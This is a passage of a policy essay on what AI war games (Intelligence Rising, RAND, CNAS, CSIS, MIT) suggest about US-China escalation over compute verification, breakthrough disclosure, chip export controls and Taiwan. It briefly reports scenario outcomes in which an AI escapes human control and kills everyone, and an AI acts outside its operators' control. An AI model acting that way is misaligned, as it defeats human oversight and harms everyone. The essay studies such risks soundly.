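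The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma model suggest the same problem. If Washington thinks the shared cost is 10 while Beijing thinks it is 30, Washington accelerates no matter what Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but it has to accelerate too because it expects Washington to.

These are one player's recollections of one game of each version, and the organizers don't appear to have published their own report on either. In the Chinese-led game, a random draw set the AIs' goals, so bad luck may have contributed to the result. Time was also short, because play began about nine months before superintelligence. One organizer thought China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal early on. A fairer test would repeat both versions many times, with the same starting date and AI goals.

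### What inspectors would see

Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose secrets. The agency's inspectors could examine a nuclear power plant without learning much about the host's conventional forces. To check a general-purpose AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the host plans to use it. A rival could use this information to copy the best ideas or look for weaknesses in every military system that relies on the model.

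Inspections can also expose targets. Mueller warns that openness about AI may make a rival less suspicious but more capable of attacking. For instance, a complete list of data centers and their cooling systems would help an inspector check a compute cap, but it would also help a saboteur plan an attack. Supporters of MAIM might welcome this exposure, but it would undermine a strategy of hiding and dispersing data centers.

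The defection check in Intelligence Rising omits this trade-off. Teams spend effort on verification, but the published rule doesn't require them to reveal any secrets. A facilitator could add the trade-off by making it easier for a team to hack any site it has inspected. If players then refused inspections they would otherwise have accepted, that would support Vaynman and Volpe's argument.

Engineers are looking for ways for data centers to reveal less to inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code computed from all the data that enters or leaves a data center. If the inspector later asked, the operator would have to show that the work it declared matches the recorded fingerprints. A match would satisfy the inspector that the data center wasn't doing undeclared work. Someone would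 still have to judge whether the declared work complied with the treaty, which may require examining it more closely.

### What verification could detect in 2026

Inspectors could already visit known data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections as ready for use and says they have the strongest precedent in existing treaties. But inspections take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring designed to expose deception. The researchers who described such audits said they were not yet feasible.

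Inspectors can sometimes check chips without traveling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspections as relatively established. In one form, an auditor tells someone at the data center where to point the camera, to confirm that restricted chips are where their owner says. A newer idea is to ask owners at short notice to send particular chips back, which they could do only if they still had them. The paper rates both methods as relatively invasive.

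Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are used for. Software could sort the work on monitored chips into permitted and forbidden kinds, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Improvements to training data could also be hard to detect, even though they can make an AI more dangerous.

As of 2026, verification is best suited to catching very large violations. Under an agreement, inspectors would very likely know about the big clusters of chips, but a cheater might keep small data centers secret. These sites matter little if dangerous AI requires an enormous training run, but they matter more if researchers there find methods that need far fewer chips, which they could then use at other secret sites. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of its analysis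 and doesn't settle whether a cheater could use them instead.

Governments could try out some of these methods before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with American export controls, since officials enforcing them need to know where restricted chips are and who is using them. This would show how often the checks fail and how chip owners try to evade them. The trial would be one-sided, however, because a treaty with Beijing would probably also require American companies to open their data centers to inspectors working for China.

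## Does announcing a breakthrough reassure a rival or provoke it?

Even without a treaty that obliges it to show inspectors its data centers, a government can tell a rival that it has made an AI breakthrough, or it can keep quiet and hope the rival doesn't notice. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario offers some evidence of how officials might react to news of a rival's progress. Girven writes in RAND's newsletter that China "announces" a $200 billion program to reach AGI. But in the after-action report, by Predd, Chessen and Smith, the players learn of the program from American intelligence agencies, which report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue AGI within 12 months.

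The two versions describe different moves. Players might discount a public announcement because it could be a boast meant to attract engineers or impress people at home. A decision that spies have uncovered is harder to dismiss that way. If Beijing was also trying to keep the decision secret, players may suspect that it wanted a head start.

### A Chinese program and an American claim

In the second turn, an American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. A committee that has been discussing how to keep up with China now has to consider whether an American company has already won.

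The players first had to decide which claims to believe. The Chinese program's deadline implied that AGI was a year away, and the company had a reason to make its results sound important because it was asking for help. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad well enough to judge such claims. The players also wanted a framework for working with the companies, so that Washington wouldn't have to invent one during a crisis.

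Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some looked for ways to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these measures would speed up American AI without directly harming China's, but Beijing might still see them as preparations to win.

Players who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Players argued about how the United States would be in danger if China crossed the threshold first, and wanted a quick way to find out whether the advantage would last. Their estimates of the time left depended partly on how they defined AGI. A government may have years to adapt if AGI means a program that does office work well, but only weeks if it means a machine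 that can design its own successor.

Players also responded differently to the same intelligence report, depending on which danger they thought was worse. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

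These findings come from analysts' reading of six runs, which would be 60 to 96 people at the series' usual 10 to 16 players per run. The organizers didn't assign players their beliefs, so the findings can't show that a belief in first-mover advantage causes aggression. A player who already favored confronting China might have adopted the belief because it supported that policy.

Intelligence Rising gives some reason to doubt that whoever first builds radically transformative AI will dominate everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that teams often reached it at the same time, so several powers remained. The game's rules may contribute to this result, since all the teams follow lines of research that the designers laid out in advance. But if the result is realistic, a government that hears of a rival's breakthrough may have less to fear than the more aggressive players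 in Two Moonshots believed.

News of a crash program can also make people who would prefer restraint less willing to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint depends on each country's confidence that its rival is holding back too. A credible report that Beijing intends to reach AGI in 12 months would destroy much of Washington's confidence. The same logic applies to an American program. Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's division on global and emerging risks, warns in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AGI might spur China to race the United States, even though the project would make sense if keeping the American lead were the only concern.

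### A breakthrough that comes to light through its effects

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that can analyze, write and repair software. The Americans discover this partly because their spies begin to lose access they have had for years, as LING MAO comes online and patches Chinese networks at unprecedented speed. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter commentary on RAND's report, describes six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials.

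Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a major typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacks could also have come from an AI its operators no longer control, or from a third party exploiting the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures, such as sabotaging LING MAO or exploiting the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought preventing it could justify the risk of retaliation.

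The commentary doesn't separate the players' reactions to the breakthrough from their reactions to the attacks that followed. A committee that has just seen hackers disrupt American banks might well favor retaliation even if LING MAO didn't exist. The words "many" and "several" also come from a commentator's summary of what RAND's analysts found, so we can't use them to estimate how often officials would escalate.

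LING MAO's first known act was defensive, but it still gave the Americans a use-it-or-lose-it argument. As China repaired its own software, the Americans could see their advantage shrinking and had a reason to use it quickly.

Announcing the system might not have helped Beijing avoid this. If Chinese officials had said in advance that they were about to repair the country's networks, Washington would have been less likely to mistake the repairs for preparations to attack. But American spies would also have had several weeks' warning that they were about to lose their access, which could have made them act sooner.

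If the US president told Beijing that he knew about LING MAO, Chinese officials might work out how he knew and close whatever access remained. He could warn the public and America's allies without giving details, but they would then have less reason to believe him. The commentary describes what players wanted to do about LING MAO but doesn't mention whether they would have disclosed what they knew. It reports that they lacked reliable intelligence about the system and about how far comparable American models had progressed, so they couldn't have given Beijing a confident account of either side's abilities.

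### What a government gains and loses by revealing

Suppose an American AI has found a flaw in Chinese air-defense radar software that would let Washington blind the radars for several hours. It is January, and American officials think Beijing is planning to attack Taiwan in April.

If Washington reveals the flaw in China's radars, Beijing may postpone an attack planned for April because it can no longer count on shooting down American aircraft. But Chinese engineers will then know what to look for. If they need six months to fix the radars, the flaw will stop deterring Beijing in July, and Washington will have lost a weapon it might need later. The disclosure also gives Beijing a new reason to spend money on its own AI, so it may end up stronger than if Washington had said nothing.

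If Washington hides the flaw, it keeps the weapon, and Beijing has no new reason to speed up its own work. But a secret weapon can't deter anybody, so Beijing may attack in April as planned. The secret may also come out. If Chinese spies have a 10 percent chance of discovering it each month, they have about a 47 percent chance of doing so within six months and a 72 percent chance within a year. If they do, Beijing will fix the radars and wonder what else Washington is hiding.

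Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), an article on secret military capabilities, that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should consider how well the rival could then counter it and how easily the government could replace it. If the American AI finds a new flaw every month, Washington loses little by revealing one. It could even show Chinese officials how the flaw works, which would be a credible signal because a government without such an AI would have nothing to show. Washington has a stronger reason to keep the radar flaw secret if it is the only one the AI has found.

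AGI is a harder case because engineers can't remove the threat with a patch. A government that learns its rival has AGI can try to build its own, steal the model, sabotage the project or make a preventive attack. These responses work best before the rival has turned its AGI into better weapons and defenses, so a trailing government that hears an early announcement knows it still has time to act. The leader might therefore prefer to wait until its defenses are ready before announcing. If that took a year and the monthly chance of discovery was again 10 percent, the secret would have only a 28 percent chance of lasting long enough.

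An announcement also shows rivals that the breakthrough is possible. Researchers who know that a method works can stop debating whether to try it, and investors or ministers may be more willing to fund it. An announcement can therefore prompt a rival to start its own effort, even without technical details.

How much the leader loses by announcing a breakthrough depends on how long its lead would otherwise have lasted. New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (2023) summarizes a RAND report on military space planning that distinguishes being first to invest, to reveal, to maneuver and to employ a capability. It measures the advantage of moving first against what would probably have happened if the mover had waited. By this standard, announcing could be Washington's better choice even if Beijing reacts badly, because Beijing might have reacted worse to discovering the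 breakthrough on its own.

Washington could also tell the Chinese government privately. Shuhei Kurizaki argues in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) that a private threat can work because it lets the other leader give in without being publicly humiliated. In the radar example, Xi Jinping could call off the attack without ever explaining why, whereas the same decision would look like surrender if an American president had described the flaw on television. But a private message risks less of the sender's reputation, so the recipient may suspect a bluff, and it doesn't warn other countries.

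At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman privately mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without saying that it was an atomic bomb. Stalin showed little interest, but his spies had already told him about the project. Because he knew how much Truman was leaving out, the remark revealed too little to reassure him. According to Marshal Georgy Zhukov's memoirs, Stalin said privately that evening that Soviet scientists would have to speed up their work.

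Cyber capabilities are especially hard to use as signals. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among the characteristics of cyber conflict difficulty in signaling intent, the importance of surprise, and the likelihood that states will use cyberweapons in a first strike. A government can display a missile and still fire it later, but a cyberattack that relies on an unknown flaw may stop working once the government demonstrates it.

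Hiding a cyber capability may be risky too, because a rival can plan around forces it can see but has to guess at hidden ones and may assume the worst. Intelligence Rising would be a good way to test this, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that cyberwarfare was widespread in its games, especially for espionage. An organizer could give two groups the same cyber capability and let only one group's rival see it.

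### Who breaks the news

Publicly revealing an advantage can discourage a rival from one hostile move and give it a motive for another. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said publicly that American nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack and retaliate with at least as much as the Soviets could use in striking first. This exposed Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles as false. The speech was meant to strengthen deterrence, but some historians think it also encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

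Companies announce breakthroughs for commercial reasons. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, describe near-daily news of technical advances. An intelligence officer in Beijing who reads that an American company has reached AGI has to decide whether the company is right, exaggerating to raise money, or using an easy definition. The officer may also wonder whether the White House approved the announcement, though the White House might have first learned of the breakthrough from the announcement itself.

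The American company in Two Moonshots brings its claim of AGI to Washington and asks for help. If the government quickly agrees to give it money and classified data, Beijing might take that as official confirmation. The government could test the model first, but the players who believed in a first-mover advantage thought they had little time to spare.

A government has the least control over what its rival learns when a breakthrough leaks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in Intelligence Rising. This is an impression from 43 games, and they give no rate of theft. If real AI companies are as vulnerable to theft, a government that hides a breakthrough should plan for its rival to find out. The rival may even get a working copy, which would shrink the government's lead.

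A leak can also be wrong or incomplete. The Institute for Security and Technology included this problem in its 2025 exercise, which ended with news of a possible Chinese AGI. The organizers concluded that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for such fast and ambiguous threats. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. The published results don't cover how the players responded to the news or whether the China team confirmed it, denied it or stayed silent.

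The July 2026 war game for two House committees had a more definite premise. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, it examined what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, said it was time to gain "a decisive American lead". His comment fits the pattern of responding to a rival's progress by accelerating, but it is one politician's statement in a press release, and he may have held the same opinion before the game.

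None of these exercises compared a breakthrough that a rival announced with the same breakthrough discovered by spies, so they can't show which is more provocative. A test could give every group the same facts about a Chinese AGI and change only the source. Some groups would learn of it from a private call with Xi, others from a company's press release, and the rest from an intercepted message. Some of the private calls could include an offer to let American experts test the system, to see whether openness reassures anyone. Observers would count how many groups chose to accelerate, asked for talks or recommended sabotage.

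Governments could make announcements easier to interpret. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States track when frontier systems cross important performance thresholds, and that its diplomatic channels with China cover the possible emergence of AGI. If the two governments agreed beforehand on what a given test result meant, a Chinese official could report one to Washington without a dispute over whether it counted as AGI. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) predicts that either country's approach to AGI will raise tensions but notes that both want to avoid a war that begins with a misunderstanding. Shared definitions would help prevent such a misunderstanding, but a government that understood the news correctly and believed that coming second would ruin it would still have a reason to act.

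## Do export controls and sanctions restrain a rival or push it to act?

A government that fears falling behind a rival in AI can try to slow the rival down without attacking, by using export controls or sanctions. Export controls forbid companies to sell products such as advanced chips to the rival. Sanctions cut the rival's companies or banks off from trade and finance. Both are low on the escalation ladder, above announcing a breakthrough and below sabotage.

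Players tend to use export controls and sanctions early. An embargo doesn't kill anyone, so a team can order one without deciding whether it is at war. The rival also knows who imposed it, which it may not know after a cyberattack. A president who regrets an embargo can end it by signing an order, but that doesn't undo all of its effects. For example, a Chinese company that has switched to Huawei's chips may not come back to Nvidia's.

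Supporters of controls expect them to gain time and give Washington something to trade for an agreement. Critics fear that a government with no hope of catching up will act while it still can. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders care only about keeping up in AI and believe that sabotaging American data centers would give them a 25 percent chance of doing so. If they see a 40 percent chance of catching up peacefully, they wait. If an embargo cuts that chance to 10 percent, sabotage looks better. But if the embargo also weakens China so much that sabotage has only a 5 percent chance of working, they wait. Supporters and critics disagree about which of these situations an embargo creates.

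### Economic games over Taiwan

CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) reports on an online game in April 2021, in which 30 people from government, industry and civil society played the United States, China and Taiwan. In the scenario, corrupted code had stopped production at three Taiwanese chip plants for two months, and nobody knew whether the cause was a software failure or a cyberattack. The teams made four moves, each covering a year.

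In the simulation described in Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*, the China team relied heavily on economic tools. It offered access to Chinese markets and subsidies for joint research, kept up restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports, and bought stakes in foreign chip companies. It used military power to support these measures or to distract from them. The organizers wanted to study pressure short of war, so the team's choices partly reflect its assignment.

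The US team tried to persuade Taiwan to share its technology and build advanced plants abroad. Taiwan refused because its chip industry gives Washington a reason to protect it, and relations between the two suffered. Becca Wasser, who helped design the game, said that whatever the United States tried alone "really fell flat" (Barnes, 2022, *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China*). This was partly because the rules gave joint actions a better chance of success. CNAS ran the game once, and the result is better evidence of how hard it is to get allies to cooperate than of how China would respond to an embargo.

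Bonny Lin, a China specialist at CSIS, told Barnes that chips wouldn't be among Beijing's top three considerations in deciding whether to use force against Taiwan. That counts against the fear that controls lead to war. But she said this in January 2022, before Washington cut off China's access to the best AI chips. Chinese leaders might also rank chips higher if they came to believe that AI would decide the military balance.

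Retaliation in kind seems more likely than war. CNAS conducted two tabletop exercises for *Containing Crisis* (2021), one about Chinese aggression against Taiwan and the other about a possible Chinese purchase of technology with military uses. It reported that China was the most willing to use the widest range of economic tools.

CNAS later ran a game on how the United States and its partners might use sanctions against China. *No Winners in This Game* (2023) mainly concludes that limited sanctions may not change Chinese policy, while the United States and its partners may hesitate to impose severe ones that would hurt their own economies. The executive summary doesn't give the number of players or runs.

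According to the summary, governments would also have to show well before a conflict that they were ready to impose harsh sanctions if they wanted to deter Beijing. They usually find the political will only once a crisis has begun, so Beijing may underestimate what they will do. Technology controls also take years to have much effect. If China were 12 months from AGI, an embargo on new chips would leave it with all the chips it had already installed. These findings cast doubt on whether economic pressure restrains a rival in a crisis, but they don't show that it provokes an attack.

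### Three years of retaliation at MIT

The most detailed account of economic retaliation comes from a game at MIT in June 2023, in which thirty experts played nearly a dozen countries over two days (MIT Security Studies Program, *2023 US-China Economic Conflict Simulation*). Gilboy and Heginbotham (2023) describe the moves in *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China*. The game is set in 2025, after Taiwan has elected a president who favors a separate identity. Beijing has responded with military exercises and customs rules that disrupt the island's trade, and the US president wants economic options that avoid a military conflict.

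In the first year, the US team raised the pressure with tariffs and financial sanctions. China restricted exports of industrial materials, including chemicals needed to make medicines, which surprised the US team. China also sold American financial assets, possibly as a defensive move, but the sale added to the impression that it was attacking.

The next year, the US team froze some Chinese bank assets, imposed export controls on high-tech components, and organized its allies to stop investing in China. Japan banned exports of high-tech equipment. China increased spending at home and worked with India and Russia to get around the sanctions. It also offered Europe better trade terms while hinting that it might support Russia's war in Ukraine. The Europeans paid more attention to the threat than to the offer and increased their support for Taiwan.

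In the third year, Beijing offered to de-escalate if Taiwan gave up some symbolic sovereignty and sent detailed customs data to the mainland. At the same time, the China team considered much broader export restrictions, which one participant called a "murder-suicide package." The United States and its allies backed military escorts for ships bound for Taiwan. The game ended before anyone knew whether Taiwan would concede or the conflict would turn military.

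By then, China's output in the organizers' economic model was 11 percent below what it would have been without the crisis, compared with 4 percent for the United States and 32 percent for Taiwan. After the first year, the China team had few ways left to increase the pressure without hurting its own economy at least as much.

This one game gives some support to both readings. Pressure may have encouraged Beijing to offer a deal, though Beijing asked for concessions from Taiwan as part of it. But both sides were preparing riskier measures, and a team that has run out of economic options may turn to military ones. Gilboy and Heginbotham conclude that heavy sanctions deter best when governments apply them early and all at once, but the game didn't test this because the US team increased its sanctions year by year. A sudden, severe embargo is also the kind most likely to convince a weaker rival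 that waiting is hopeless.

The American advantage grew as allies joined in, but real allies might not join. CNAS (2026) examines Singapore, India and Germany as possible members of a sanctions coalition over Taiwan and finds that the cooperation of all three is far from guaranteed.

### A chip embargo in a race for AGI

A game of Intelligence Rising in Paris, described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, came closer to testing an embargo in an AI race. Its 12 players included former officials and AI researchers. About an hour into play, with the story set in 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

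This supports the critics' reading, but only weakly, because the warning came from the moderator. The evidence would be stronger if a China team had chosen to invade and explained that the embargo had left it no better option, but TIME doesn't report an invasion. The teams kept racing and spent almost nothing on safety, and in 2027 one of them released an AI that escaped human control and killed everyone.

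The embargo gave the US team extra months that it could have used for safety research or negotiations, but TIME doesn't report that it did either. The value of a delay depends on how the leading team uses it, which an organizer could measure by recording what teams do in the turns after an embargo.

### The White House exercise of 2022

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he had started a planning process in 2022 to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments and the government's science and intelligence offices met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, partly by "playing them against each other" under different circumstances. The details and results are classified, and TIME doesn't report how many officials took part or how many scenarios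 they played.

In October 2022, the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced chips for training AI. The exercise took place the same year. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* describes the exercise and the controls together, but neither The Verge nor TIME says that one caused the other.

*Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes a separate origin for the controls. About six months before they took effect, two officials who worked on technology and national security, Tarun Chhabra (now at Anthropic) and Jason Matheny (later head of RAND), told the Commerce Department's Alan Estevez over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. Sullivan's exercise might still have influenced the details or strengthened support for the policy.

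Sullivan told The Verge that the scenarios assumed "continuity of the export control policy," so the controls may have been a fixed part of the exercise, though he could have meant the narrower restrictions inherited from Trump's first term. Either way, officials didn't consider a rollback, which Sullivan said was perhaps "a failure of imagination." Even a declassified record would therefore probably provide little evidence on whether an offer to lift controls can end a crisis.

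The 2022 controls changed what Beijing could expect. For years, American officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in chips. That September, Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible." Chinese companies had been able to keep buying better chips, only later than everyone else, but now they had to expect the gap to grow unless China could make its own. CSIS describes the rules, which also restricted access to chipmaking equipment, as a comprehensive scheme to impair China's progress in AI and supercomputing.

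### Chips and minerals in late 2026

The United States has since both loosened and tightened its export controls. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-most powerful chip at the time, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut. Sullivan called this a gift to China because he thinks a lack of chips is the main thing holding back Chinese AI. The most advanced chips remained off limits, and the United States tightened its controls just before the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026.

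Supporters of chip sales to China argue that sales can also slow its progress. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, thinks American chips take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technological growth. Beijing may agree, since it had just told its biggest technology companies to stop buying from Nvidia. If Beijing would rather build its own chip industry than depend on American suppliers, an offer to resume sales gives Washington less leverage than it might expect.

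China has answered American controls with its own, mostly on minerals. It began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after Washington expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of both minerals to the United States. It restricted several rare earths in April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, and announced far broader rules that October. These curbs let Beijing threaten economic harm in return without using force.

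Beijing responded more mildly to the November 2026 restrictions and left its ban on gallium exports suspended. So far, the controls have led to economic retaliation and a push for Chinese-made chips, with no military attack. But Chinese leaders may still expect to catch up, and the critics' prediction applies only if they lose that hope.

### Can lifting controls end a crisis?

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China suspended its newest rare earth rules for a year. In exchange, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The trade calmed that dispute, but both governments could restore the restrictions later, and the main American chip controls stayed in place.

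CNAS had tested a similar bargain with tariffs that March, in a full-day game with five teams that it ran once (Kilcrease and Gertz 2025, *Game Over*). Most of the American tariffs were part of the scenario. Europe and North America depended heavily on the US market, so at first they held back from retaliating and negotiated for relief. They also played down security disputes to keep the talks going. The European team, for example, described American military exercises around Greenland as a demonstration of NATO's strength.

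China got a smaller deal, with limited tariff relief that both teams regarded as short-term. Partway through the game, the organizers, playing Trump, had announced that he wanted a "big, beautiful deal" with Beijing, and the US team had to drop or pause its harshest measures against China. The result gives some support to the idea that economic pressure creates leverage, but the organizers had pushed the American players toward the deal, and the game wasn't about AI.

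Kilcrease and Gertz also found the US team less willing to give up tariffs meant to build domestic industry, since those tariffs work only if they stay in place. Chip controls have the same problem, because Washington can use a control to keep China behind or trade it away for an agreement, but not both. If American officials say they want the largest possible lead, Beijing has reason to doubt that they will ever give up the controls that protect that lead.

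None of these games tested an offer to lift chip controls in return for limits on AI. In the earlier example, an embargo left Beijing with a 10 percent chance of catching up, and sabotage would raise that to 25 percent. Suppose a deal would raise it to 40 percent if Washington kept its word, but leave it at 10 percent if Washington didn't. Beijing would then prefer the deal to sabotage only if it thought Washington was more likely than not to keep its word. An exercise could give some China teams an offer that Washington could cancel at any time, and others an offer that released an agreed number of chips after each successful inspection. The organizers could then count how many teams in each group chose to attack.

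## Is Taiwan where an AI crisis turns into a war?

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so China could slow American AI by blocking their export, or try to capture the chip factories. Chinese teams in Intelligence Rising have done both, and the AI race has usually continued.

The most important plants belong to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the AI chips that Nvidia designs. In a 2021 study for the American chip industry, Antonio Varas and colleagues estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, which began volume production in late 2024, so Taiwan's share is probably lower now, but the island would still be very hard to replace. Defense Priorities, a Washington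 think tank, points out that chipmaking requires enormous investment, precise conditions and sophisticated know-how, and that a lack of substitutes makes any disruption costly.

A company that can't buy new chips can still use the ones it has. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American companies have 100 units of compute and add 10 a month, while Chinese companies have 20 and add 1 a month from plants in China. If a blockade of Taiwan cut the American additions to 2 a month, the Americans would have 106 units after three months instead of 130. After a year, they would have 124 instead of 220, still almost four times the Chinese total of 32. A Chinese government that expected AGI within three months would therefore gain little from a blockade, but one that expected the race to last for years might gain a lot.

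### Invasions for the sake of chips

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that Taiwan often came up in Intelligence Rising but rarely decided the outcome of a game. Teams seldom used military force before the last stage of play. When they did, they usually used it around Taiwan or in a naval blockade of China.

In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the main factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military invaded and took over TSMC's plants. The facilitators don't say how many games they count as recent, so this could mean two invasions or ten. It is still the best evidence from these exercises that a race for AI could lead to a war over Taiwan.

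The invasions set American and other Western AI companies back significantly, because they could then get chips only from plants outside Taiwan. The games assumed that TSMC would be producing in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. In some games, China also restarted the captured plants and used the chips. That might be much harder in reality, even if the plants were intact, because they depend on foreign equipment and on engineers who might flee or refuse to work.

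A blockade had milder effects. In one example, China stopped Taiwan's chip exports, which slowed AI research at American companies, and the US team responded. The two sides contained the escalation, but the game's global stability score fell. This score starts at 7 out of 10 and, in the facilitators' example, drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mostly because of problems caused by AI or hostile moves between the United States and China. The facilitators generally found that cutting the chip supply slowed but did not stop AI progress, and that it increased mistrust.

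The rules may partly explain why Taiwan rarely decided a game. Intelligence Rising combined a team's researchers, data and compute into a single measure of its capacity for AI research, so a team that lost its chip supply still had its researchers and data. At a participant's request, the designers later added an option to track compute separately. This might have drawn players' attention to Taiwan, but the facilitators don't say whether the invasions happened mostly in games that used it.

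War also made the AI race more dangerous. The facilitators report that military conflict never improved the last stage of a game. It destroyed data centers, deprived teams of talented researchers and safety research, and gave them a strong incentive to deploy their AI in a hurry. A Chinese team that invaded Taiwan to slow American AI could therefore make the American team less careful with the AI it already had.

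### Wars over Taiwan without an AI race

Conventional war games suggest that China would have trouble capturing the plants. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* describes 24 runs of a war game in which China invades Taiwan. In most of them, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. Every run began with an invasion, so the results can't show what would lead Beijing to launch one.

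CSIS ran its basic scenario three times, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. In two runs, Chinese troops failed to capture a major city and ran out of supplies within 10 days. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept it closed most of the time, and their position was indefensible by the 21st day. Tainan has some of TSMC's most advanced plants, but an army that can't supply its troops is unlikely to get a chip plant running. The war could also quickly draw in Japan if China attacked American forces based there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

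*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) reports on a later CSIS series of 26 games that tested whether a blockade would be safer for China. In 21 of them, CSIS staff played both sides and kept each side's level of escalation fixed to see how the fighting would go at that level. Outside experts played the other five and could escalate as far as they liked with conventional weapons.

Each of these five free-play games had teams for China, the United States, Japan and Taiwan, with two to four players on each. The players included retired generals and admirals, former senior officials and scholars, but none were from China. Each game covered three to five weeks of the blockade in about six hours.

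Two of the five games turned into general war even though the teams were reluctant to escalate. American missiles hit the Chinese mainland, and Chinese missiles hit Guam and Japan. In most of the free-play games, teams responded to what they saw as escalation with small escalations of their own.

Sides usually escalated because they thought they were losing. In Byman and Cancian's *Wargaming a Chinese Blockade of Taiwan* (2025), an interview about the wargames, Mark Cancian describes a common sequence. China began by using its coast guard and maritime militia to harass ships bound for Taiwan. Taiwan's military could defeat them and sink many of their vessels, so China brought in its own military. Taiwan then asked the United States for help, and the Americans sometimes joined the fighting.

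Attempts to show restraint often failed because the other side misunderstood them. For example, a Taiwanese team might attack Chinese ships off the coast but spare those in port, hoping that China would spare Taiwan's ports in return. The Chinese team would see an attack very close to home and expect the ports to be next. Cancian concluded that such signals need a verbal explanation. But in Proud Prophet, neither side believed the other's explanations, so explaining may not be enough.

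In other free-play games, the teams found a way to de-escalate. The Chinese and American-led teams could talk after each round of moves. Eric Heginbotham, who helped run the games, said at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that all the teams often wanted a way out, because even those that weren't losing saw risks ahead. In the invasion games, by contrast, one side often thought it was winning and kept fighting, and sometimes both did. Jacob Heim of RAND, who played on a Chinese team in the blockade series, said a strong invasion option gave his team more freedom to escalate, since it could invade if the blockade failed.

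In the runs with fixed escalation levels, both sides lost far fewer people when the fighting stayed limited. When China used only submarines and mines and Taiwan fought without American forces, Taiwan's side lost 2,256 lives and China lost 206. When both sides fought a wider war, the American-led coalition lost 20,529 and China lost 13,515. These estimates are based on the crews of lost ships and aircraft and exclude deaths on land.

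Two wars in five games does not mean that the chance of a real war is 40 percent. The organizers told players to make the most effective moves they could, not the ones real governments would probably make. They also ruled out nuclear weapons, so a team could bomb the Chinese mainland without fearing nuclear retaliation. Real leaders would probably be more cautious.

Cancian recommends that Washington and Taipei prepare offers in advance that would let China declare victory and end the blockade without winning any real concession. He also suggests that American forces could give diplomats a week or two to build a coalition before taking direct military action. In an AI race, an American government might find that delay harder to accept if it feared losing its chip supply.

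### When an AI agent played Beijing

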